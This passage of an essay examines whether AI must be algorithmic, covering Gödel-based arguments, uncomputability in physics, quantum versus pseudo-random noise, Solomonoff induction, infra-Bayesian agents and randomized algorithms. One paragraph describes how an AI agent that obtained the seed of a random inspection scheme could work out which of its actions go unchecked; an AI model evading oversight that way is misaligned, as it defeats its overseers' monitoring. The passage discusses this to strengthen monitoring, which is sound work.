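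For any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this statement". If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict *G*. Since *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, so *G* is true.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm produces everything human mathematicians can prove. Its results are then the theorems of some formal system *F*.
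2. *F* is consistent, because mathematicians reason soundly.
3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove its own statement *G*.
4. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. They can therefore prove something that *F* cannot, which contradicts the first step. So no algorithm can do everything they do.

The usual objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that much as well. To drop the "if", mathematicians would have to prove that *F* is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If mathematicians are running *F*, they can believe that their reasoning is consistent but, like the machine, cannot prove it. They would also have to know which system *F* is, and nobody has written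 down the rules of a human mathematician's reasoning.

Mathematicians also cannot take their own consistency for granted. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed to be pure logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the axioms led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, so the argument should be about what they would accept after careful reflection. But then someone has to show that this idealised mathematics is consistent, which is no easier.

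A mathematician who trusts *F* can add "*F* is consistent" as a new axiom and then prove *G*, and so can a program. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) notes that, for any statement a theory leaves unproved, one can construct another theory that proves it. The new theory has an unprovable statement of its own, and neither people nor programs reach the end of this series of theories.

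The AI proofs of 2026 do not refute Lucas and Penrose, because they concern ordinary mathematics rather than the AI systems' own Gödel statements.

### Whether physics needs "non-algorithmic understanding"

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from minds to the universe. It assumes that a finished theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system that has a finite list of axioms and includes arithmetic, and that space and time would follow from those axioms. Gödel's theorem then implies that the system cannot prove some true statements. The paper takes these to be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.

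To cover such facts, they add a truth predicate, which marks statements as true, and give it a set of axioms that no algorithm could list. They call this "non-algorithmic understanding" and hold that it is a real part of nature. Any simulation runs an algorithm, so it would leave these truths out. In UBC Okanagan's press release *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025), Faizal concludes that the universe "cannot be, and could never be, a simulation".

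In an earlier essay, *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete* (2025), Faizal and colleagues suggest that what happens to a quantum state during measurement is neither random nor algorithmic. This is a stronger claim than that the world is random, so connecting a computer to a random-number generator would not meet their objection.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers these arguments by distinguishing between proving things about a system and running it. Redden's example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid are either alive or dead. A cell is alive on the next turn if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. Anyone can apply this rule with pencil and paper, but no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. The game can still run, because filling in the next grid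 doesn't require that answer.

The same could be true of the universe. To show that no algorithm can simulate it, Faizal and colleagues would need an example of a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question. Redden points out that nobody has found one. Without such an example, Gödel's theorem is not evidence that the universe is uncomputable, though this doesn't prove that the universe is computable.

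Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable problems in physics. One theorem shows that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum system of a certain type, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But the theorem is about idealised materials of infinite size. A computer with enough time and memory could calculate the energies of any finite sample, and the sample's behaviour does not depend on solving the undecidable problem.

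Their argument about black holes also relies on a misstatement of a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The theorem limits a formal system's ability to prove that a particular string of digits has no short description. They instead present it as saying that a formal system cannot prove any statement above a certain level of complexity. The statement that a particular random billion-digit number equals itself is extremely complex, since nothing much shorter could describe it, yet its proof is trivial.

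An AGI has to match people at intellectual tasks, so even if physics contained an uncomputable process, it would limit an algorithmic AGI only if people could use that process in their thinking. For example, being unable to compute the exact state of a black hole would not make an AGI less capable than people, who do not know that state either. Penrose believes people do use an uncomputable process, through quantum events in the brain, but the main reason to believe this is the argument from Gödel's theorem.

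### Putting randomness into the machine

One proposal for making AI safer is to stop developing fully deterministic chips for running it and to use hardware with quantum randomness instead. People can reconsider a goal and decide that it is wrong, and an AI system that could do this might abandon a harmful objective instead of pursuing it. Supporters of the proposal think that free will, if it exists, must come from quantum events, since only these could free a decision from physical causes. They admit that nobody can yet check whether human decisions work this way.

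Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, see a possible benefit in unintended randomness. Rounding errors can make a large language model answer the same prompt differently, and the network can amplify tiny differences into quite different text. Because such a run can never be repeated exactly, they call it "mortal" and compare it to a living thing. They suggest that this randomness may help language models produce an endless variety of new behaviour and even grasp meaning, which in their view cannot make a difference if everything is fixed in advance.

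Both ideas raise the question of what physical noise could add to good pseudo-random numbers. Suppose an engineer runs two copies of a language model that are identical except that one draws each token using a quantum device and the other uses a cryptographic generator with a secret seed. Cryptographers design these generators so that no practical computation can tell their output from true randomness. If the quantum copy regularly gave better answers, running the model and marking its answers would be such a computation, and the generator would be broken. No one has proved that these generators are secure, but if one were broken, the engineer would need a better algorithm rather than a quantum device.

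Bell took a similar view of his own experiment, which depends on choosing the measurements independently of the particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument that a perfectly deterministic device could be "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand" if it was extremely sensitive to its starting conditions. One of the 2015 teams chose its measurements by combining bits from three sources, one of which was a fixed sequence made from the digits of π and from films and television programmes.

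Quantum hardware would not give a machine free will in any useful sense either. If a model gives a 90% probability to obeying an instruction and 10% to refusing it, a quantum device picks between the two at those odds, just as a pseudo-random generator does, and its pick depends no more on the machine's reasons than the generator's would. If some inner will steered the device towards better choices, the device's output would correlate with what the machine was deciding. Physicists could look for that correlation, and finding it would contradict current quantum mechanics.

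Reconsidering a goal does not require chance. A deterministic program can change its plans when it receives new information, as a chess program does after every move by its opponent. If an AI system has a harmful goal, the ability to recognise the harm would help. A random change could just as easily turn a good goal into a bad one.

The examples in Karelin and colleagues also work with pseudo-random numbers. One is Avida, an artificial-life program whose random mutations come from an ordinary computer. Another is robots that cope better with the real world after training in a noisy simulation. Karelin and colleagues also suggest that models have improved because of their indeterminism, but the evidence is mainly that capability and indeterminism increased together. Larger models tend to be more capable, and they also need more processors working in parallel, which makes rounding errors harder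 to control. Meaning can also affect a program's output without indeterminism. For example, a deterministic translation program translates "bank" differently in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

Karelin and colleagues accept that indeterminism is not enough by itself. They propose a test: if engineers can remove the randomness without affecting how a system behaves, the randomness had no constructive role. Sampling may well pass this test, since a model that always picks the most probable token writes differently. But sampling can use pseudo-random numbers. To test rounding errors, engineers would have to make the arithmetic repeatable and see whether the answers got worse.

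Unrecorded noise has a safety drawback because it prevents engineers from replaying failures exactly. Karelin and colleagues acknowledge that irregular behaviour makes systems harder to evaluate, audit and align in high-stakes fields such as finance. Engineers could reduce the problem by saving the random numbers, which would take up only 4 megabytes for a million tokens at four bytes per token. But a system with a saved record is as repeatable as one with a saved seed, so it loses the "mortality" that was supposed to make it lifelike.

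Quantum randomness has an advantage when someone is trying to predict it. Suppose a company inspects one in every hundred actions of an AI agent and chooses them with a pseudo-random generator. An agent that got hold of the seed could work out which actions nobody would check. A quantum device has no seed to steal, and physicists have used Bell tests to build generators whose output no adversary can predict without breaking basic physical principles, such as the ban on signals faster than light. *Notes to Bell's Theorem* (Myrvold et al., 2024) explains that this would hold even if the world were deterministic underneath, because nobody could get at the hidden information. But the company needs this unpredictability in its inspection system, not in the agent. It could also get much of the benefit more cheaply by guarding the seed and often replacing it with a new one taken from ordinary electrical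 noise.

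## Theorems on what an algorithm can learn about a random or uncomputable world

An AI system only has to predict its observations well enough to act on them, even if some physical process turns out to be uncomputable. Mathematicians have proved how well an algorithm can predict observations when the world is random, or when it contains something no algorithm could reproduce. Many of these results concern an idealised learner that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

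### How Solomonoff induction works

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in a sequence of observations. A weather record, for example, might have a 1 for each rainy day and a 0 for each dry day. The method uses every computable probability model, meaning every program that reads the bits so far and gives a probability for the next one. One model might give rain a 50% chance every day, while another predicts rain every seventh day.

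Each model starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A 10-bit model gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit model about one in a million. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this as a way to follow both Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

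The learner predicts by taking the weighted average of all the models' predictions. After seeing each bit, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its model gave that bit and then rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose there were only two models, one giving rain a 90% chance each day and the other 50%, with starting weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The first forecast would be 58%. After ten wet days in a row, the 90% model would have almost 99% of the weight, and the forecast would be just under 90%.

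It makes little difference whether the models themselves involve chance. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a version of the mixture that contains only deterministic programs and gives the same probabilities as the original, up to a constant factor. In their example, there is a cat behind one of two doors and a dog behind the other. Someone who is 60% sure that the cat is on the left has two deterministic theories, weighted 60% and 40%. A learner that considers only deterministic worlds can therefore still give probabilities.

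### Bounds on its errors

A common way to score forecasts is to assign a loss of −log₂ *p* bits when an event with forecast probability *p* occurs. The loss is one bit for a forecast of 50%, two bits for 25%, and zero for a correct forecast made with certainty. The mixture gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that a particular model gives it, so its total loss can exceed that model's by at most *K* bits. If the best model takes 1,000 bits to write down, the learner's total loss will never exceed that model's by more than 1,000 bits, even after a trillion observations.

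This bound holds for every sequence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it needs no assumption about how the data arise, and that an adversary could even choose them.

Solomonoff proved a stronger result for data that come from a computable probability model, μ. The learner's error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities for 0 and 1 and the true ones. Over an infinite sequence, the expected total error is at most *K*(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant that does not depend on μ. Because this bound is finite, the learner's predictions must converge to the true probabilities. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a 1,000-bit model is about 693. A forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so the learner should make fewer than 35,000 forecasts that bad.

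The bound on total error can overstate the errors a learner will make later. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated picture. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the bound on total error is very large. But after seeing the picture once, the learner needs only a short program to copy it, so a separate bound on future errors is small.

### Predicting a biased coin

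If someone tosses a biased coin forever, the sequence of results is almost certainly uncomputable, and the coin's exact bias may be uncomputable too. A short program can still predict the tosses by Laplace's rule, which gives the next head a probability of (*s*+1)/(*n*+2) after *s* heads in *n* tosses.

If the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, a forecaster who knew that the chance of heads was 70% would lose about 881 bits, and Laplace's rule would lose about 886. Over a million tosses with the same share of heads, Laplace's rule would lose about 10 bits more than the informed forecaster, out of a total of roughly 881,000. Nobody can avoid the rest of the loss, because the tosses are random.

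Solomonoff induction does almost as well, since Laplace's rule is one of the computable predictors it combines. Rathmanner and Hutter show more generally that if some computable predictor performs well in an uncomputable environment, Solomonoff induction does too. Randomness in the world therefore doesn't prevent an algorithm from learning. Predicting the coin doesn't require Solomonoff's idealised method, because Laplace's rule runs on any computer.

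### A sequence that defeats any given program

A program can do worse at predicting a computable sequence than a random one. For example, a program that predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie, is wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A programmer could add a rule for alternating bits, but the improved program would fail on some other sequence.

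The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. If the predictor outputs definite bits, one can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. If the predictor gives probabilities instead, the program prints a bit that received 50% or less. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step, which is no better than always predicting 50%.

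Ebtekar and colleagues add that a rival making the opposite predictions needs only about as much computing time as the original. Adding this rival to the mixture does not solve the problem, because the new mixture also has a rival.

Unlike the weather, a human opponent with a copy of an AI system could run it to find out its next prediction, then act to make that prediction wrong. Making the predictor uncomputable would not stop an opponent who could still see each prediction in advance. Drawing predictions at random would help, since the opponent could no longer know them beforehand.

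### A device that solves the halting problem

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines a world that contains something uncomputable and useful. Aliens offer to sell Earth sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve it, just as none can answer Turing's question about printing. Scientists test a free sample and find no mistakes. But the AI system that protects Earth from fraud uses Solomonoff's weights, and none of its models can solve the halting problem. It therefore gives the aliens' claim zero probability and attributes the correct answers to luck.

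Dai considers letting the AI use models that run on a stronger machine, one that can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. The same difficulty then recurs, because the stronger machine cannot solve its own halting problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, replied in Dai and Yudkowsky's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009) that Solomonoff's method is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. If a computer could follow people's reasoning about the boxes, that reasoning is already among the programs in the mixture.

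How much the AI would lose therefore depends on its task. It could not predict all the box's answers in advance, but neither could people, and both could ask the box. Using the answers is easier. A short predictor can take the answer "this program will stop" as data and predict that anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it stop. The AI's total loss can exceed the predictor's by at most the predictor's length in bits, so the AI has little room to keep treating the box as merely lucky. People could not fully verify the aliens' claim either, since no amount of running a program can confirm that it will never stop.

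The bound on total loss doesn't rule out a learner that does unexpectedly well on some bits and keeps failing on others. Suppose the scientists put every question to two boxes and record both answers. The second answer always repeats the first, so the even-numbered bits are predictable even if the odd-numbered ones follow no computable rule. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes such a sequence on which ordinary Solomonoff induction never becomes reliably confident about the even bits. The sequence uses the learner's own predictions to choose the odd bits.

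The difficulty arises because the standard mixture includes programs that may stop partway through a sequence, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proves that if these probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the mixture eventually learns any computable rule that correctly predicts some of the bits, whatever the other bits are.

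An algorithmic agent would therefore be at little disadvantage compared with people. It could not include the aliens' full claim among its models, but it could test or use the box in any way that people can write down as a procedure. The comparison would be less favourable to the agent if Penrose were right that human thought is uncomputable, since people might then have methods that are missing from the mixture.

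### Why real systems can only approximate it

Solomonoff induction avoids Putnam's argument only because it is uncomputable. If a program could calculate its predictions, a second program could print the less likely bit at every step, and the mixture would give the first *n* bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the second program is one of the models in the mixture, with a fixed weight of, say, one in a million, so the mixture must give those bits a probability of at least one in a million, however large *n* is. These two bounds contradict each other once *n* reaches 20.

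Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this argument and then show how far from computable the method is. A computer can estimate the probability of a sequence by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's contribution when it prints that sequence. This estimate can only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimate can move in either direction. If the two estimates are 0.008 and 0.010, the prediction is 80%. If further computing raises them to 0.009 and 0.020, the prediction falls to 45%.

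The predictions eventually settle on the right values, but nobody can tell when they are close. Leike and Hutter call such a quantity limit computable and compare the procedure to an algorithm that people can stop at any time for a provisional answer. The rescaled version is also limit computable. Removing the programs that print only a finite sequence instead may give a result that is not even limit computable, depending on the universal machine (the Turing machine that runs the programs).

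Kusum studies a way to include a predictor among its own models. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints each bit half the time and there is no contradiction. The oracle therefore has to be random, but it is an idealised device that no ordinary program can fully reproduce.

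A real system can only approximate the ideal mixture, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much prediction error this can add. They consider a predictor whose expected total loss is at most η bits above the mixture's when worlds occur in proportion to their weights. Averaged over those worlds, the extra squared error is at most proportional to η. But in a particular world whose shortest program has *K* bits, it can be as large as about η × 2ᴷ. Ignoring constant factors, if η is a thousandth of a bit, this is about 1 when *K* is 10 and about a million when *K* is 30.

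Li and Teng construct a bad case from an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns very low probability. After this opening, their approximate predictor predicts 50% for a long time, regardless of the data. This barely affects its average score, but it makes its predictions poor in a world where the opening is certain to occur. They suggest this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare environments. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of how safely a system will behave in unusual situations, and making its outputs random would not fix its poor predictions there.

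### Whether the theory justifies learning from experience

Any learner needs some preference among theories before it sees data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Given that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But for each of the 19 possible answers, the same number of rules fit those three examples. Past success with simple rules does not help, because it is evidence about the future only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past.

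Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff's preference for short programs does not solve this problem, though some researchers think it does. Sterkenburg takes two conditions from Putnam, that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. The diagonal argument shows that no method can meet both. Solomonoff induction meets only the first, and once a programmer decides when to stop calculating, the resulting program no longer meets that condition.

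Sterkenburg does not think that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction gives engineers much guidance either. The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, so someone could choose a machine that makes almost any existing learning program count as an approximation. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that advocates cannot dismiss this problem by appealing to long-run behaviour, because no computable approximation behaves like the ideal method in the long run.

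Ebtekar and colleagues make the choice of universal machine less arbitrary by giving the machine access to all the information that the learner's designers already have, such as existing software and data. They prove that a rival can outperform the method by at most the amount of additional information about the data in the rival's code, plus a constant. A rival whose code contained next year's sports results could do better, but its designers would have no way to obtain those results. The method still needs unlimited computing power.

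Sterkenburg's objection seems right for actual programs, all of which work better in some worlds than in others. But it is not a reason to replace deterministic algorithms with randomized ones, because adding coin tosses to a learning program gives it no information about which patterns are likely.

### Planning when no model fits the whole world

Practical AI systems face a similar difficulty even if physics is computable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it. No agent could therefore use an exact model of its surroundings, so the true model will lie outside its hypothesis class, and error bounds that assume otherwise will not apply.

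Infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, allows models to be incomplete. Each model is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one, which means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the simple example of drawing a ball that may be red, where the set is a range between a lowest and a highest probability of red. The agent calculates each action's worst expected result over the whole set and chooses the action whose worst result is best.

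Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people are harder to predict and may change their behaviour in response to the robot. Suppose the robot can carry a tray through the kitchen, for a reward of 0.9 if the kitchen is clear and 0.2 if it is crowded, or along a corridor for a guaranteed 0.6. Its model gives only a range for the chance of a crowd, from 10% to 60%. In the worst case the kitchen has an expected reward of 0.48, so the robot takes the corridor. A conventional agent that put the chance at 30% would expect 0.69 from the kitchen and choose it.

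The approach has guarantees for both prediction and action. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) describes a forecasting method for a countable list of such models. If the true distribution belongs to one of the sets, the forecasts converge to that set, and the method does not have to learn the details that the model leaves open. Kusum proves a similar result for Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, with an error bound that depends on the length of the program describing the allowed range of probabilities.

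For actions, Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's total reward with what it could have secured if it had known a true model from the start and planned for the worst case. In the settings they study, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. With a hundred times as many rounds, that average is about ten times smaller.

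The robot is guaranteed an average reward that approaches at least 0.6. If its class also contains a true model in which the chance of a crowd never exceeds 20%, the kitchen is worth at least 0.76, and the guarantee rises to 0.76. A model that allows anything to happen is always true, but it guarantees only the best worst-case outcome, so the designers still need to include models that are both true and reasonably narrow.

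The agent may also do worse than the best action in hindsight would have done. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the worst-case value of the true model is an easier target than the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the easier target because, in some problems, the shortfall against the harder one must grow exponentially with the length of each task.

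Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar guarantee for multi-step tasks. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a version for finite problems, in which each distribution also has a fixed offset that counts towards the expected reward.

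An algorithm can calculate everything the agent needs for this. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm draws its actions at random from probabilities it has calculated, which the deterministic restriction would forbid.

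## Theorems on when a random choice beats a deterministic one

Appel and Kosoy's agent draws its actions at random, as some other agents do. In several well-studied problems, an agent that may choose at random can guarantee a result that no deterministic agent can, usually because an opponent can predict a deterministic agent's choices or because the agent lacks the memory or computing time to choose better. Randomness also makes some safety guarantees possible.

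### Prediction from expert advice

Suppose a program has to predict each morning whether a share price will rise or fall. It has two advisers, one who always says "rise" and one who always says "fall". If the program is deterministic, an adversary who controls the price can use Putnam's method and always move the price the opposite way to the prediction. After 100 days the program has made 100 mistakes. But only one adviser is wrong each day, so the better one has made at most 50.

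A program that tosses a fair coin each day is wrong half the time on average if the adversary must set the price before the coin lands. But it ignores all advice, even from an adviser who is right on 90 days out of 100. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, takes advice into account by giving every adviser a weight of 1 and reducing that weight each time the adviser is wrong.

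Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, goes through the proofs for a version that starts each expert with a weight of 1 and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The deterministic program makes whichever prediction has more weight behind it. When it errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. With *n* experts, the total is therefore at most *n* × (3/4)ᴹ after *M* mistakes. If the best expert has made *m* mistakes, its weight is (1/2)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total, so *M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

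The randomized program makes each prediction with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If 30% of the weight is on the wrong side, the program errs with probability 30% and the total weight falls by 15%. Adding up these losses shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. For two advisers and *m* = 50, this is about 71. The deterministic bound is about 123, so it gives no information about a run of 100 days.

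The bound improves if the program penalizes mistakes less, multiplying a mistaken adviser's weight by about 0.79 instead of 0.5. Its expected mistakes over *T* = 100 days are then at most *m* + √(*T* ln *n* / 2), or about 56. If the better adviser makes only 10 mistakes, the bound falls to about 16.

Randomness helps most when the experts are almost evenly split. If experts holding 51% of the weight are wrong, the deterministic program always errs, while the randomized one errs with probability 51%. An adversary can produce such splits repeatedly.

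The guarantee fails if the adversary can see the coin tosses in advance. Yudkowsky imagines recording a string of quantum random bits and giving one copy to the program and another to the adversary. The program chooses as before, but the adversary can now make every prediction wrong. Seeing only past tosses would not help the adversary, because each toss is independent.

The program also does not need a coin if it can answer with a probability. Suppose it forecasts a 50% chance of a rise every day, and its penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. It loses half a point a day, the same as the coin-tosser's expected loss. The deterministic restriction puts the program at a disadvantage here only if it has to answer "rise" or "fall".

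### Games against an opponent who can predict

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player who follows a fixed rule loses every round to an opponent who knows the rule, while a player who tosses the coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does.

A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing between moves. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, and the opponent has one that prevents a better average.

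The best random strategy may favor one option over another. Suppose a museum has one guard and two rooms, with a $900,000 painting in the first and a $300,000 painting in the second. A burglar who has learned the guard's routine will enter whichever room is empty. The best fixed routine is to stay in the first room and lose the cheaper painting. But if the guard chooses at random each night, with a 75% chance of picking the first room, the burglar can expect $225,000 from either room. Randomizing therefore saves $75,000 on average, even if the burglar knows the odds.

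A mixed strategy of this kind protects a player from being predicted, but it can miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a random player wins only a third of the rounds on average against someone who always plays rock, while a deterministic player who notices the pattern can win them all. Yudkowsky describes randomness as an "antidote to intelligence" because it stops the opponent from predicting the player's moves without making the player any cleverer.

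A deterministic AGI would therefore be at a disadvantage mainly against opponents who could predict it. Such opponents could include anyone with a copy of the system, who could rehearse an attack until it worked and then repeat it exactly.

### An agent that cannot remember

Randomness can also help an agent that has no opponent. In 1994 Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan studied agents that choose actions based only on what they currently see. Their example amounts to a robot moving between two rooms that look identical. In one room the left button earns a point and sends the robot to the other room, where the right button does the same. The wrong button loses a point and leaves the robot where it is.

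A deterministic robot without memory has to press the same button every time, because it always sees the same thing. It earns at most one point before getting stuck in the other room, where it loses a point at every step. A robot that chooses at random presses the correct button half the time, so its average score is zero.

A robot with one bit of memory does even better than the random one. It remembers its last press and always switches to the other button, so it loses at most one point at the start and then gains a point at every step. The random robot beat the first robot only because the first robot lacked this bit of memory. A pseudo-random generator would also need memory, to keep track of its place in the sequence.

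If two identical delivery robots meet in a corridor and run the same deterministic program on mirror-image inputs, they may keep moving into each other's way. Random moves would soon separate them, but so would a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first. It is often easier for an engineer to give machines the memory or distinct identities they lack than to justify using randomness.

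### Agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, if each player tries to predict the other's move by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Even without this regress, two deterministic players could not both predict correctly, because one would copy the move it predicted and the other would do the opposite.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles in 2015 to remove this paradox. Kusum later used these idealised devices for a predictor that includes itself among its models. In the game, each player's program queries the oracle about whether the other program has more than a 50% chance of showing heads. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the chance is exactly 50%.

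Suppose that after a yes, the matching player shows heads and the other player shows tails. If either had more or less than a 50% chance of showing heads, following the answers would lead to a contradiction. The only consistent solution is that both show heads exactly half the time.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can give consistent answers about all such programs at once. They also showed that agents who use it to maximise their expected reward reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The oracle lets agents reason about others as complex as themselves. Randomness can therefore make mutual prediction consistent in theory, but the result doesn't give engineers a practical method.

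### Whether more thought could replace the randomness

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that noise is never the source of an algorithm's ability. He reasoned that if adding randomness improves an algorithm, some step of the original must have been doing worse than chance, and a programmer who understood why could usually write a better deterministic version. He credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with the same view.

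Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, gives the example of a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it. Trying combinations at random takes 160,000 attempts on average. A program that works through them in order never repeats one, so it needs about 80,000 attempts on average and 160,000 at most. Both improvements follow from knowing that the combination doesn't change.

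Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to expert advice. The bounds cover the worst case, where events are arranged to cause as many mistakes as possible, but in most worlds events don't depend on the predictions this way. If 70% of the cards in a well-shuffled pack are blue, always guessing blue is right 70% of the time, while guessing blue at random 70% of the time and the other color otherwise is right only 58% of the time. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the deterministic weighted majority algorithm would do better than the randomized version on most real problems. One commenter simulated experts who made independent mistakes and found that it did.

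A randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, one for each sequence of coin tosses. If the problems come from a fixed probability distribution, at least one of those deterministic algorithms must score as well on average as the mixture does, though finding out which may be hard.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replying in the comments, agreed about the average case but pointed out that randomness provably helps in the worst case. In his first example, a program has to decide whether a third or two thirds of the bits in a string are 1s. A random sample gives the right answer with high probability. Another commenter objected that the comparison was unfair because the deterministic program had to be certain.

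Aaronson then gave an example in which the deterministic and random programs both always give the right answer. A string has a million bits, of which exactly 250,000 are 1s, all in the same half, and the program has to find out which half. Finding a single 1 is enough. A deterministic program may have to check 250,001 bits, because the first 250,000 it checks may all be 0s. A program that checks bits at random has a one-in-four chance of finding a 1 each time, so it needs about four checks on average.

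Yudkowsky did not dispute the result, but wanted computer scientists to replace "in the worst case" with a description of an adversary who can read everything in the program except its random bits. Aaronson called theoretical computer science "mathematicized paranoia" and said that researchers assume the worst case because they don't know which inputs the world will supply, not because they think it is hostile.

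Ordinary data can also be close to the worst case without anyone intending it. Other commenters mentioned quicksort, which sorts a list by choosing one item, dividing the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeating the process on each part. If the program always chooses the first item and the list is already sorted, a million items require about 500 billion comparisons. Choosing items at random reduces the expected number to about 25 million.

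The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Yudkowsky makes exceptions for adversaries and for cases where further thought is not worth the effort. These exceptions cover much of ordinary computing. But banning physical noise would barely reduce performance in these cases, because pseudo-random choices usually work just as well when the data do not depend on the seed.

### Removing randomness from efficient algorithms

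Complexity theorists study whether randomness can make problems much faster to solve. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may toss coins, as long as it answers correctly at least two thirds of the time on every input. Repeating the algorithm enough times and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as desired.

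Most theorists expect P and BPP to be equal, but their general method for removing randomness, called derandomization, depends on unproven assumptions. *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* (Doron, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2026) describes its starting point, a function that is too hard for circuits of a certain size to compute. The method turns it into a generator whose output such circuits can't distinguish from random bits. A deterministic program can then run the randomized algorithm with every possible seed and take the majority answer. With 20-bit seeds this means about a million runs, so even successful derandomization can make a program much slower.

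Identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a complicated algebraic formula always equals zero, still seems to need randomness. A program can substitute random numbers for the variables and check whether the result is zero. If it chooses each number from a million values, a degree-100 formula that does not always equal zero gives zero with probability at most one in 10,000. With two independent tests, the probability of getting zero both times is at most one in 100 million.

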